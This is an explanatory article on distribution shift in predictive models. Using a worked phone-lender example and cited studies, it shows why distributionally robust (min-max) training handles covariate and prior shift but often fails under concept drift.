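# Concept drift and worst-case training: why min-max robustness fails when the feature-label relationship changes, and which assumptions make the problem tractable

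## What can change between training and use

A predictive model uses known facts about a case, called features (X), to predict an unknown one, called the label (Y). For example, a bank may want to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan, or a hospital whether a patient is developing sepsis. Developers fit the model to training data, which consists of past cases where both X and Y are known. Users then apply the model to new cases where only X is known. The time, place or population those new cases come from is called the target setting.

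Standard theory assumes that new cases come from the same probability distribution as the old ones, but often they don't. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009) introduced the term dataset shift for any difference between training and use in the joint distribution of inputs and outputs. Its example is a spam filter that takes a few years to build, while the spam changes. The loss in performance can be serious. *Learning from a Biased Sample* (Sahoo, Lei and Wager, 2022) cites the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals use to warn clinicians of sepsis. Its maker reported a score of 0.73, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means that every sick patient ranks above every healthy one. An outside team found 0.63 on patients at Michigan Medicine. A follow-up analysis suggested that the way sepsis presents and the other illnesses patients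 have both differ between hospitals.

Those two explanations call for different remedies, and a very small example is enough to separate them.

### A lender with two kinds of customer

A phone company lends small sums to its customers. It knows only how much airtime each customer buys. Half have high top-ups (H) and half have low ones (L). The repayment rate is 90% among H customers and 40% among L customers. The company wants to lend to people who will repay and refuse people who won't, and it considers both kinds of mistake equally bad.

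With a single feature, the best rule follows the majority in each group, so it lends to H customers and refuses L customers. It errs in 25% of cases because it lends to the 10% of H customers who default (5% of all customers) and refuses the 40% of L customers who would have repaid (20% of all customers).

Lenders like this exist. *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Loan Repayment* (2017) documents the relationship they rely on. In *Three Population Covariate Shift for Mobile Phone-based Credit Scoring*, Speakman describes a lender that enters a new market, where it has no repayment records and does not know how borrowers' features are distributed.

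### Covariate shift, prior shift and concept drift

The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of every combination of features and label. The lender has four: 45% of customers are H and repay, 5% are H and default, 20% are L and repay, 30% are L and default. Probability theory allows two ways of splitting these numbers into factors:

$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X) = P(Y)\,P(X \mid Y)$$

P(X) is the mix of customers, here split evenly between the two groups. P(Y|X) is the feature-label relationship, here the repayment rates of 90% and 40%. P(Y) is the overall repayment rate, 65%. P(X|Y) is the mix of customers among repayers and among defaulters. About 69% of repayers are H, compared with about 14% of defaulters.

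Both products give the same four numbers, so either can be used to describe the training data. The choice matters when the distribution changes, because one factor may change while the other stays the same. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) bases the choice on which variable causes the other. It uses P(X)P(Y|X) where the features determine the label, as a card user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, and P(Y)P(X|Y) where the label determines the features, as a disease produces symptoms.

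**Covariate shift** is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. Suppose the lender expands into a poorer region where only 20% of customers are H, and each group repays at the same rate as before. The rule now errs in 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 40% = 34% of cases, because more customers belong to the group whose repayment is harder to predict. It is still the best rule available, since the majority outcome in each group has not changed.

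**Prior shift** is a change in P(Y) with P(X|Y) the same. Label shift and target shift are other names for it, and *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) adds global drift to the list. Suppose 85% of customers in the new market repay, while repayers and defaulters each have the same make-up as at home. Then 67% of L customers repay, and the lender should stop refusing them. P(Y|X) has therefore moved as well. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* has the medical version, in which a pandemic raises the probability that a patient with given symptoms has the disease. But the new relationship follows from the old one by Bayes' rule, as soon as someone knows the new P(Y):

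$$P_{\text{new}}(Y \mid X) \;\propto\; P_{\text{old}}(Y \mid X)\,\frac{P_{\text{new}}(Y)}{P_{\text{old}}(Y)}$$

**Concept drift** is a change in P(Y|X) itself. Taken literally, this definition also covers most prior shifts, so we use the term only for changes that the formula above cannot produce. Suppose that in the new market heavy top-ups come mostly from street airtime resellers with precarious incomes, while salaried people buy little because their employers pay for their phones. If 40% of H customers and 90% of L customers now repay, the rule errs in 75% of cases, and the best rule is its opposite.

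| Setting | Share of H | H who repay | L who repay | All who repay | Error of "lend to H only" | Best rule and its error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 50% | 90% | 40% | 65% | 25% | H only, 25% |
| Covariate shift | 20% | 90% | 40% | 50% | 34% | H only, 34% |
| Prior shift | 61% | 96% | 67% | 85% | 28% | everyone, 15% |
| Concept drift | 50% | 40% | 90% | 65% | 75% | L only, 25% |

In the concept drift case, the mix of customers and the overall repayment rate are the same as in training, so a lender who watched only those two figures would see nothing wrong.

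The term "concept drift" predates the formula. According to lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University, early work on classifiers grew out of research on how people and machines learn concepts such as "circle", where learning a concept meant sorting instances correctly. If the concept changed, so did the correct mapping from features to labels. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives an everyday example: the names of soft drinks, which vary across the United States.

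Papers use these terms inconsistently, so anyone reading the older ones should check the formula as well as the term. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found one definition of covariate shift that required P(Y|X) to change, the reverse of the usual meaning. They define concept shift as a change in P(Y|X) with P(X) fixed where features cause labels, and as a change in P(X|Y) with P(Y) fixed where labels cause features. The Carnegie Mellon notes also give both versions. *TAFFY* (2026) calls a change in P(X|Y) with fixed class proportions conditional shift, which avoids confusion with the other meaning of concept shift.

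The same change can count as concept drift under one version but not the other. Suppose the lender also has a middle group M, and a third of its customers fall into each of H, M and L, with repayment rates of 90%, 65% and 40%. If the new market has more M customers, equally fewer H and L customers, and the same repayment rate in each group, the overall rate is still 65%. P(X|Y) has changed while P(Y) has not, so this is concept drift under the label-first version. Yet P(Y|X) is also unchanged, so the old model's predictions are as good as before for each group. When a model is used to predict Y from X, the harmful change is a change in P(Y|X).

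In practice, both factors usually change together. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set this case aside as rare and, in their view at the time, "impossible to solve". Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, treat it as normal, which seems closer to what a lender entering a new country should expect. They also point out that one can compare P(Y|X) between two settings only for feature values that occur in both. If the new market has customers with no top-ups and the old market had no such customers, there is no old repayment rate to compare with theirs.

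### Ordinary training and worst-case training

To compare models one needs a loss, a number ℓ(f(x), y) that measures how bad it is for model f to predict f(x) when the label turns out to be y. The lender's loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The expected loss under a distribution Q is the average over the cases that Q generates,

$$R_Q(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big],$$

and for the lender this is just the error rate.

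Nobody can compute the expected loss in the target setting without knowing its distribution. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), puts the average over the n training cases in its place and picks the model that makes it smallest:

$$\hat f_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

With enough data, empirical risk minimisation (ERM) comes close to minimising expected loss under the training distribution P. Sahoo and colleagues stress that the formal case for ERM depends on the target distribution also being P.

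Worst-case training drops that requirement. The developer writes down an uncertainty set 𝒰, a collection of distributions that the model might meet, and solves

$$\min_f \; \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \; R_Q(f).$$

The supremum, sup, is the least number that no expected loss in the set exceeds, and can be read as "the highest". The min-max objective is therefore to choose the model whose highest expected loss across the distributions in 𝒰 is lowest. The field that studies this objective is distributionally robust optimisation (DRO).

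Suppose the lender thinks that H customers could make up anywhere from 20% to 80% of the new market, with repayment rates fixed. Lending only to H customers and lending to everyone both do worst when the H share is 20%, with error rates of 34% and 50% respectively. Refusing everyone and lending only to L customers do worst when the H share is 80%, with error rates of 80% and 84%. The min-max choice is therefore to lend only to H customers, which guarantees an error rate of at most 34% for every mix in the range.

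The guarantee doesn't cover distributions outside the set. Under the reversed repayment rates, the same rule is wrong in 75% of cases. Sahoo and colleagues say the set has to be large enough to contain the true target distribution, but not so large that it makes the model needlessly cautious. They also note that no one can learn a useful rule from the data if nothing links the training distribution to the target.

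### How the training data come to differ

Data can go wrong at more than one stage before reaching a model. Kush Varshney's *Trustworthy AI* (2021), a set of slides from IBM Research, distinguishes the construct space (what one means to capture), the observed space (what one records) and the raw data (the cases one ends up with). Measurement leads from the first to the second, and sampling from the second to the third.

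The lender wants to know whether a customer can and will repay, but its data might record whether a payment reached the company's system within thirty days. Many fields face the same gap. In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) studied how data scientists turn vague ideas, such as a patient's "healthcare need", into variables that a model can predict. Measurement bias occurs when features or labels stand for something other than what people take them to stand for, or when staff record them differently in training and use.

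Sampling bias means that cases enter the training data with the wrong frequencies. In a well-known example from credit, a lender learns whether customers repay only after lending to them, so the data leaves out the applicants its previous rule rejected. Credit scorers call attempts to correct for these missing applicants "reject inference".

Researchers commonly match the stages to the shifts, as Varshney's *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2022) does in its chapter on distribution shift. They pair sampling bias with prior shift and covariate shift, and measurement bias with concept drift. In the example, if the company loses half of its L records at random, the mix of customers in the data changes but the repayment rates don't. If instead its payment system in the new country misses a third of the repayments that H customers make, their recorded repayment rate falls from 90% to 60%, even though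 their behavior hasn't changed.

As a first guess the pairing is useful. It is not exact, and it fails in both directions.

Take sampling first. Let s = 1 mark the cases that enter the training data. Bayes' rule gives the relationship among them:

$$P(Y \mid X, s=1) = P(Y \mid X)\,\frac{P(s=1 \mid X,Y)}{P(s=1 \mid X)}$$

The fraction equals 1 if, among customers with the same X, selection does not depend on Y. Moreno-Torres and colleagues classify shifts by what selection depends on. Selection that depends on neither X nor Y causes no shift, selection on X alone can cause covariate shift, and selection on Y alone can cause prior shift. Selection that depends on both can cause covariate shift, prior shift or concept drift.

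Selection can depend on Y even before anyone knows who will repay, because it can depend on an unrecorded trait that predicts repayment. Suppose a quarter of L customers have steady jobs and 85% of these repay, against 25% of the rest, which gives the familiar 40% overall. In the past, branch staff lent to L customers only if they had a steady job, and never wrote this down. The records then show L customers repaying at 85%, and a model built on those records will lend to all L customers. The records are accurate, and the error comes entirely from which customers they include. Top-ups alone cannot correct it, so methods for this case have to assume a limit on how strong such selection can be.

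Concept drift can also occur when measurement is faultless and records are complete, because the world has changed. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy as the common example in credit. Cai and colleagues list three sources of change in P(Y|X): measurement error, changes in how people behave, and changes in the distribution of unrecorded factors. Measurement bias does not always cause a shift. If the payment system misses the same repayments in both countries, the training and target distributions match, and the model predicts the faulty labels as accurately in the target country as in training.

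Unrecorded factors may be the most common source of concept drift. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) reports that changes in P(Y|X) are prevalent in tabular data, such as lending and hospital records, and suggests that missing variables are often the reason. For example, if three quarters of L customers in the new country have steady jobs, instead of one quarter, then 70% of L customers repay instead of 40%, even though people with and without steady jobs behave as they did before. A lender who recorded employment would see a covariate shift, while one who recorded only top-ups would see concept drift. Cai and colleagues therefore suggest, as one remedy, searching for further features that make the relationship similar in both settings.

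## Protecting a model when only the mix of cases changes

Sampling bias that depends only on the label, or only on the features, changes how often each kind of case appears but not what those cases are like. A lender that enters a market with more defaulters, or with fewer high top-up customers, still meets the kinds of people already in its records. Worst-case training suits this situation because the old data contain everything it needs except the new frequencies.

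To see why, write P for the training distribution and Q for the target distribution. If Q gives no probability to cases that never occur under P, the expected loss under Q is a weighted average over P:

$$R_Q(f) = \mathbb{E}_{P}\big[w(X,Y)\,\ell(f(X),Y)\big], \qquad w(x,y)=\frac{Q(x,y)}{P(x,y)}$$

This formula alone doesn't help much, because estimating the ratio takes labelled data from both settings, as Kouw and Loog (2019) point out in *A review of domain adaptation without target labels*. But if one conditional distribution stays the same, it cancels. Under prior shift, P(X|Y) cancels and the weight is Q(y)/P(y), a ratio of class frequencies. Under covariate shift, P(Y|X) cancels and the weight is q(x)/p(x), where p and q are the feature distributions in training and in the target setting. The developer is then unsure only about some frequencies, and can use the training data to estimate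 the expected loss for any frequencies they try.

### When the class frequencies are unknown

Suppose the lender expects prior shift but has no idea what share π of the new customers will repay. Let e_R be a rule's error rate on repayers (it refuses them) and e_D its error rate on defaulters (it lends to them). Its overall error is

$$R(\pi) = \pi\, e_R + (1-\pi)\, e_D .$$

This is a straight line in π, so it is highest at one end. Gilet, Barbosa and Fillatre (2021), in *Box-Constrained Optimization for Minimax Supervised Learning*, state the general result that a rule's worst-case risk over all possible class frequencies is its largest per-class risk. The min-max problem is therefore to make the larger of the two error rates as small as possible.

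If the company lends only to H customers, it wrongly rejects the 30.8% of repayers who are L customers and wrongly lends to the 14.3% of defaulters who are H customers, so its worst case is a market where everyone repays. It can reduce its worst-case error by also lending to a randomly chosen fraction t of L customers. This lowers the error on repayers to 30.8% × (1 − t) and raises the error on defaulters to 14.3% + 85.7% × t. The worst-case error is lowest when the two error rates are equal, which happens at t = 14.2%, where both are 26.4%.

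| Rule | Error on repayers | Error on defaulters | Worst case over all class frequencies | Error in training (65% repay) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | 100% | 0% | 100% | 65% |
| Lend to H only | 30.8% | 14.3% | 30.8% | 25% |
| Lend to H and 14.2% of L | 26.4% | 26.4% | 26.4% | 26.4% |
| Lend to everyone | 0% | 100% | 100% | 35% |

No other rule has a better guarantee. If 73.6% of customers repay, L customers repay exactly half the time, so lending to them or not makes no difference to the error, and no rule can have an error below 26.4%. Statisticians call 73.6% the least favourable prior, because the lowest achievable error is highest at that repayment frequency. The guarantee raises the error in the home market only slightly, from 25% with the ordinary rule to 26.4%.

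Equal errors are not enough, since tossing a coin for each customer gives a 50% error rate on both classes. *Discrete Box-Constrained Minimax Classifier for Uncertain and Imbalanced Class Proportions* adds the condition that the rule must also be the best one at the least favourable prior.

With many classes, nobody can find that prior by hand. The algorithm of Gilet and colleagues starts from the training frequencies, computes the best rule for them, and measures its error on each class. It then moves the frequencies towards the classes with higher errors and repeats. The search works because the lowest achievable risk is a concave function of the frequencies, so any local maximum is also the global maximum. They assume that the minimax theorem holds for rules without a lottery. The lender's case shows that this is not always true, since its best guarantee without a lottery is 30.8%. The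 gap between the guarantees with and without a lottery shrinks when no single combination of features is shared by many customers.

Guarding against every possible class frequency can be too cautious, so Gilet and colleagues let experts set a lower and an upper bound on the frequency of each class. If the lender is confident that between 50% and 70% of the new customers will repay, the min-max rule is to lend only to H, with an error of at most 25.8%.

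The min-max rule can also be too cautious when correct decisions have different payoffs. *Minimax Regret Classifier for Imprecise Class Distributions* (Alaiz-Rodríguez, Guerrero-Curieses and Cid-Sueiro, 2007) describes a marketing campaign whose worst case is that there are no potential buyers, so the cautious choice is not to run it. The same happens to the lender if it counts money instead of mistakes. Suppose it gains 1 from each repaid loan, loses 1 on each default, and gets nothing for a refusal. The worst case for any lending is then a market of defaulters, so the min-max rule refuses everyone. The paper proposes minimising the largest regret instead, where regret is the gap between the rule's risk and the risk of the best rule for the true frequencies. With these payoffs, the lender again lends to H and 14.2% of L.

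A lender who can look at the new customers before deciding may not need to plan for a worst case. Under prior shift, the share of H customers in a market is 69.2% of its repayers plus 14.3% of its defaulters. If 61% of the new customers are H, about 85% of them will repay, and the lender can use that figure in Bayes' rule. Kouw and Loog describe methods that estimate the share of each class when there are many classes, using a classifier's predictions on unlabelled target cases and its known pattern of mistakes. These methods become unstable when the classifier can hardly tell some classes apart.

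### Label shift with a thousand classes

Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2020), in *Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation*, tried the worst-case approach on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They were motivated by the large differences between classes that average accuracy hides. ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, has an error rate of about 24% overall but about 80% on some classes, so its overall error would be much higher in a setting where those classes are common. The three classes with the highest error appear equally often in the training data, so rarity does not explain the difference.

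Their objective restricts the class frequencies π to those near the training frequencies p:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\pi:\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi,p)\le r} \;\sum_y \pi(y)\,R_y(\theta), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi,p)=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{p(y)}$$

Here θ is the network's parameters, R_y is its average loss on class y, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far π is from p. With a radius r of 0.1, the lender's repayment rate could range from about 43% to 85%.

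The algorithm, AdvShift, alternates between training the network and updating π. It trains the network on a small batch of images, weighting each image by π(y)/p(y). It then raises π for the classes with high loss, and pulls π back towards p if it has moved beyond the radius. Zhang and colleagues use this pull instead of an exact projection onto the permitted set because each projection took more than a minute and training would have needed about 100,000 of them. To keep training stable, they also cap the losses used to update π and keep every class frequency above zero.

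After training, they searched for the class frequencies within a given divergence that maximized each network's validation error. AdvShift lowered this worst-case error by about 2.5 percentage points compared with ordinary training, averaged over ten runs. It also beat training on balanced classes and an earlier method that puts no limit on π. On the training images the reduction reached about 8 points, so most of the gain did not carry over to new images. A radius of 0.1 worked best, and larger ones made training increasingly unstable.

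This improvement is real but modest, given that some classes start at 80% error. Zhang and colleagues list two unsolved problems. The gap between training and validation error grows with the radius, and even on the training images, the chosen radius does not match the range of shifts the network withstands. They also tried fixing π from the start at the hard frequencies found for the ordinary network. This did much worse on the easy classes, possibly because the network had to fit difficult patterns too early.

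Choi and Seo (2025), in *Deep Minimax Classifiers for Imbalanced Datasets*, explain why class weights can have little effect in large networks. Such a network can fit its training data perfectly, so the loss on every example is close to zero and stays close to zero when multiplied by a weight. They instead add log p(y) − log π(y) to the network's score for each class during training. To offset this term, the network has to raise its score for any class that π makes more common. In the ideal case, its scores then give the correct probabilities for the frequencies π. This builds the Bayes correction for prior shift into the loss.

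Finding the worst class is also difficult when some classes are small. With 20 examples and a true error of 30%, the measured error is typically off by about 10 percentage points. Choi and Seo therefore update π using only which class is worst, not how large its error is. They measure errors on data held back from training, because a network that fits its training data perfectly makes no errors on that data.

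### When the mix of features is unknown

Under covariate shift, the weight is w(x) = q(x)/p(x). If the lender moves to the region where 20% of customers are H instead of 50%, each H record gets weight 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and each L record gets 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. The weighted training error of "lend to H only" is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 10% + 0.5 × 1.6 × 40% = 34%, which equals the rule's true error in the new region.

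With many features, estimating p and q separately is hard, but University of Pennsylvania's *Lecture 4* (2024) shows a way around it. Mix equal numbers of training and target cases and train a classifier to tell them apart. If r(x) is the probability that a case with features x came from training, then

$$r(x)=\frac{p(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}=\frac{1}{1+w(x)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w(x)=\frac{1}{r(x)}-1 .$$

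In the lender example, a sample of 100 customers from each market contains 50 H customers from the old market and 20 from the new one, so r = 5/7 and w = 0.4, as before. This calculation needs unlabelled cases from the target setting but no repayment records.

Whether the weights, or a worst case over them, improve the model depends on how flexible it is. The expected loss in the target setting is

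$$R_Q(f)=\sum_x q(x)\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x),Y)\mid X=x\big].$$

The new mix q only multiplies each x's term in the sum. If a model's prediction can be set separately for each x, minimising each term gives the best model for every q. This is why lending only to H remained the best rule when the lender's mix of customers changed, and why min-max training cannot improve on it there. According to Kouw and Loog, ordinary training reaches the same optimum as weighted training when the model is correctly specified and there is enough data.

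A restricted model has to trade some cases off against others. Suppose a regulator requires the company to give every customer the same answer. In the training data, lending to everyone errs in 35% of cases and refusing everyone in 65%, so ordinary training (ERM) lends to everyone. Now suppose the company knows that H customers make up at most 30% of the target setting. Lending to everyone does worst when there are no H customers, with an error of 60%. Refusing everyone does worst when 30% are H, with an error of 55%. The min-max choice is therefore to refuse everyone, the opposite of what ERM chooses. If the share of H turns out to be 30%, however, lending to everyone would have an error of only 45%, so a company that could find out the mix would do better to use weights.

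Wen, Yu and Greiner (2014), in *Robust Learning under Uncertain Test Distributions*, based a test on this dependence on flexibility. In their game, a learner picks a model and an adversary picks weights on the training cases. The weights must be combinations of smooth bumps or of known groups such as age ranges. A linear program finds the adversary's best weights for a given model, and the learner's problem is convex if the loss is convex. The test compares the worst-case losses of the ordinary model and the min-max model. If they differ, no single model in the class is best for every mix the adversary can produce, and reweighting may help.

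On ten datasets, including survival times for 1,523 cancer patients, the test found a significant difference for linear models on only two, which covered liver disorders and cars' fuel consumption. Reweighting reduced the error on those two. Where a linear model already did well, reweighting gave no significant improvement and sometimes increased the error. Replacing the linear models with more flexible ones removed the significant differences. A more flexible model can therefore be an alternative to reweighting, though the result depends on how much freedom the user gives the adversary. Wen and colleagues note that a strong enough adversary would reveal flaws in a linear model on all ten datasets.

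Wen and colleagues also argue that reweighting matters little if some model in the class is nearly right everywhere. That model would be accurate under any mix of cases, but ordinary training may not find it. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* shows that least-squares regression can leave errors in regions that are rare in training, and that a shift towards those regions multiplies the effect of these errors by up to the density ratio q(x)/p(x). The paper gives an algorithm that avoids this amplification, using ideas from robust optimisation. A small misfit is therefore not always a reason to stay with ERM.

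### Hedging predictions where training data are thin

In *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias*, Liu and Ziebart consider the worst case over the feature-label relationship rather than the mix of cases. They take the target mix q(x) as given, for example from plenty of unlabelled data. They still assume covariate shift, so the relationship is the same in training and in the target setting, but it is known only through statistics measured in training, such as the average of each feature among the positive cases.

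In their game, the learner chooses predicted probabilities and the adversary chooses any P(Y|X) that reproduces those training statistics. The loss is the logarithmic loss, which punishes confident mistakes heavily. The solution has the form

$$\hat P(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\exp\!\Big(\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\;\theta\cdot f(x,y)\Big),$$

where f(x,y) lists the quantities that go into the statistics and θ holds the fitted parameters. The ratio is the inverse of the importance weight. Where training cases are plentiful compared with target cases, the predictions can be confident. Where there are no training cases the exponent is zero, and every label gets the same probability.

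Suppose the lender has lost its repayment records for each group and knows only that 65% of its customers repaid. For the region with 20% H customers, the ratio p/q is 2.5 for H and 0.625 for L. The method predicts that about 74% of H customers and 56% of L customers will repay. These predictions still average 65% over the training mix, but the prediction for L, the larger group in the target region, is closer to 50%. If the lender knew each group's repayment rate, the adversary could not choose different rates, and the method would return the earlier 90% for H and 40% for L.

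Liu and Ziebart compared their robust classifier with ordinary and reweighted logistic regression on four public datasets, drawing 50 biased training samples from each. On three datasets, both kinds of logistic regression did worse than always giving the two labels equal probability. The robust classifier did better than that baseline on all four. On the fourth dataset, Nursery, logistic regression beat the robust classifier because the patterns it extrapolated held in the target data. Reweighted logistic regression is a special case of the same game, in which the learner assumes that the reweighted training statistics are correct for the target setting. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) extends the approach to other losses and lets the user make different assumptions about different groups of features.

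### Large weights and missing cases

Weights correct the average loss, but they make it noisier. If a few records carry most of the weight, the model depends on the accidents of those few. A standard measure of the damage is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

roughly the number of equally weighted records that would give the same precision. With 500 H and 500 L records and a target setting of 20% H, the weights of 0.4 and 1.6 give an effective sample size of 735. But suppose only 20 of the 1,000 records are L customers and the target setting is 80% L. Each L record then has weight 40, each H record about 0.2, and the effective sample size falls to 31.

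For large samples, n_eff is about n divided by the average squared weight. Kouw and Loog report that when this average is infinite, a weighted classifier is not guaranteed to converge, however much data it gets. Liu and Ziebart give examples where the average is infinite even though both distributions are ordinary bell curves, because the target has fatter tails than the training data.

The extreme case is a kind of customer who never appears in training, such as people with no top-ups. For them p(x) is zero, so no weighting of the old records can represent them, and a min-max guarantee over reweightings doesn't cover them. Someone who only wants to judge an existing model can sometimes still bound its loss. A University of Pennsylvania lecture bounds it by adding to the training loss a penalty proportional to the distance between the two feature distributions. This bound doesn't require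 the distributions to overlap, but it assumes that P(Y|X) is unchanged and that the expected loss varies only gradually with the features. Neither assumption can be confirmed from records that contain no such customers.

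## Why the same worst case fails when the relationship changes

The methods in the previous section assume that the old records accurately represent each kind of case and that only the frequency of each kind can change. These assumptions fail if the repayment rates of H and L customers have changed. A developer might hope to cover such a change with a wide enough uncertainty set. The standard set includes every distribution within some distance of the training distribution P.

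Min-max training often fails when the feature-label relationship changes. The set of possibilities it trains against may not contain the new relationship, and even if it does, the min-max model may be the same one ordinary training would have chosen. If the set contains every possible relationship, min-max training can guarantee nothing better than a coin toss, and unlabelled cases from the target setting cannot show which relationship is the true one.

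### Relationships that reweighting cannot reach

Many uncertainty sets measure distance with an f-divergence. This takes a convex function f with f(1) = 0 and averages it over the ratio of the two distributions:

$$D_f(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_{P}\!\left[f\!\left(\frac{Q(X,Y)}{P(X,Y)}\right)\right]$$

The choice f(t) = t log t gives the KL divergence from the previous section, and f(t) = (t − 1)² gives the Pearson divergence. The uncertainty set contains every Q whose divergence is at most the radius δ and which gives no probability to cases that never occur under P. Choosing Q therefore means choosing a weight for each training case. The weight can now depend on both the features and the label, so the adversary can make H defaults more common without reweighting H repayments.

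Reweighting cannot add cases that are absent from the training distribution. If every H customer in training repaid, P(H, default) is zero, and multiplying it by any weight leaves it at zero. However large the radius, all H customers repay in every distribution in the set that includes them. A new market where 60% of them default is therefore outside the set. The same problem occurs when H defaults are possible but none appeared in the sample, because training can only reweight the records it has.

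The lender's real records do contain some H defaults, so reweighting can change the repayment rates, at a price. The KL divergence splits into a part for the mix of customers and a part for the relationship:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\mathrm{KL}(Q_X\|P_X)+\mathbb{E}_{Q_X}\big[\mathrm{KL}(Q_{Y|X}\|P_{Y|X})\big]$$

When the repayment rate of H customers falls from 90% to 50%, the KL divergence of their new repayment distribution from the old one is 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) = 0.51 nats, the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms. H customers are half of all customers, so this adds 0.26 nats to the divergence of the whole distribution. If 99% of H customers had repaid in training, a fall to 50% would give a divergence of 1.61 nats for that group, and a fall from 99.9% would give 2.76. The divergence grows without limit as defaults become rarer in the training records.

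This penalty reflects how unusual the new market would look as a sample from the old one, not how likely a recession or a new kind of customer is. Changing a relationship that looked almost certain in training incurs the largest penalty, even if that relationship depended on something fragile.

### Why the min-max model is often the ordinary one

The reversed market from the first section, where 40% of H customers and 90% of L customers repay, has a KL divergence of 0.65 from the home market, so a set with a radius of 0.7 contains it. The min-max rule over this set still lends only to H customers, so it does not hedge against the reversal.

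Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved why. Take a rule with training error p, and count each mistake as 1 and each correct decision as 0. The adversary wants as much weight on the mistakes as the radius allows. It gains nothing by weighting some mistakes more than others: replacing their weights by the average leaves the total error the same and, because f is convex, does not increase the divergence. So the adversary needs only one weight for all mistakes and another for all correct decisions. The weights must average to 1, so if the error after reweighting is q, the weights are q/p and (1 − q)/(1 − p). The adversary picks the largest q that satisfies

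$$p\,f\!\left(\frac{q}{p}\right)+(1-p)\,f\!\left(\frac{1-q}{1-p}\right)\le\delta .$$

The only thing about the model that enters this condition is its training error.

Now compare a second rule with a higher training error p′. If p′ is at least q, the second rule's worst-case error is above q, because the adversary can always raise the error somewhat. If p′ lies between p and q, the adversary needs less extreme weights to reach q from p′ than from p. These weights use less of the allowed divergence, so the adversary can use the rest to push the error above q. Either way, the second rule has the higher worst-case error, so ranking the rules by worst-case error gives the same order as ranking them by training error.

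| Rule | Training error | Worst case, KL radius 0.144 | Worst case, KL radius 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lend to H only | 25% | 50% | 81% |
| Lend to everyone | 35% | 61% | 91% |
| Refuse everyone | 65% | 88% | 100% |
| Lend to L only | 75% | 95% | 100% |

In the worst case for lending only to H customers at the smaller radius, the adversary doubles the weight of every mistake and cuts the weight of every correct decision by a third. In the resulting market 67% of L customers repay, so lending to everyone would err in only 30% of cases. But the adversary chooses the market after the lender chooses a rule. If the lender lends to everyone, the adversary switches to a market with more defaulters, where that rule errs in 61% of cases. Worst-case training judges each rule by the market that is worst for it, so it selects the rule with the fewest mistakes to magnify. Sahoo and colleagues' requirement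 that the set contain the target distribution is therefore not enough to make worst-case training useful.

The proof's ranking holds only while the worst-case error is below 100%, because models that reach 100% are tied. The proof also requires that the adversary can weight every combination of features and label separately, and that the loss on each case is 0 or 1, which excludes randomized decisions. For example, if the lender accepts all H customers and tosses a coin for each L customer, its training error rises from 25% to 30%, but its worst-case error at the smaller radius falls from 50% to about 46%. Min-max training would select this rule, although it does not get any closer to the reversed one.

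Because the number of mistakes is hard to minimise, developers train classifiers on a smoother substitute, such as the logistic loss. Hu and colleagues prove two further theorems for this case. The first assumes that the developer knows P exactly, that the model can be any function, that f is differentiable and that the loss is one of the usual classification losses. The min-max model then makes the same decisions as the best classifier for the training distribution on every input that has nonzero probability under the worst-case distribution.

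In the lender's example, a group is hardest to predict under the logistic loss when half its members repay. The adversary therefore pulls both repayment rates towards 50%, but not past it, because prediction would become easier again. The model becomes less confident, but its decisions stay the same. At a radius of about 0.24, the adversary can bring both groups to 50%, partly by reducing the share of H customers, and the model then predicts 50% for everyone.

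The other theorem applies to finite data and to any differentiable model with a single numerical output, including neural networks. Any solution that worst-case training settles on is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss, meaning that the gradient there is zero. The steeper loss gives more weight to cases the model predicts badly, so a restricted model may end up with a different boundary from the one ERM gives with the original loss. But under a mild condition, which always holds for the KL divergence, the steeper loss still targets the best decisions for the training distribution, though it is more sensitive to outliers.

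In regression, by contrast, developers often judge a model by the same loss they trained it on, such as squared error, so a steeper loss can bring real robustness. Hu and colleagues warn that outliers in the data can prevent this.

### Tying the weights together

Since the proof depends on the adversary's freedom to weight each case separately, Hu and colleagues take some of that freedom away. They assign each training case to a group z and assume that only the frequencies of the groups change:

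$$Q(x,y\mid z)=P(x,y\mid z),\qquad Q(z)\neq P(z)$$

All cases in a group now share one weight. For the Pearson divergence and a moderate radius, the worst-case risk takes a simple form, where R is the overall risk and R_z is the risk in group z:

$$R+\sqrt{\delta}\,\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_z P(z)\,(R_z-R)^2}$$

The second term measures how unevenly the model performs across groups, so two models with the same training error can now have different worst cases. The user has to supply the groups because the data don't show which ones are right. The groups could be classes, subtypes of a class, or data collected at different times and places.

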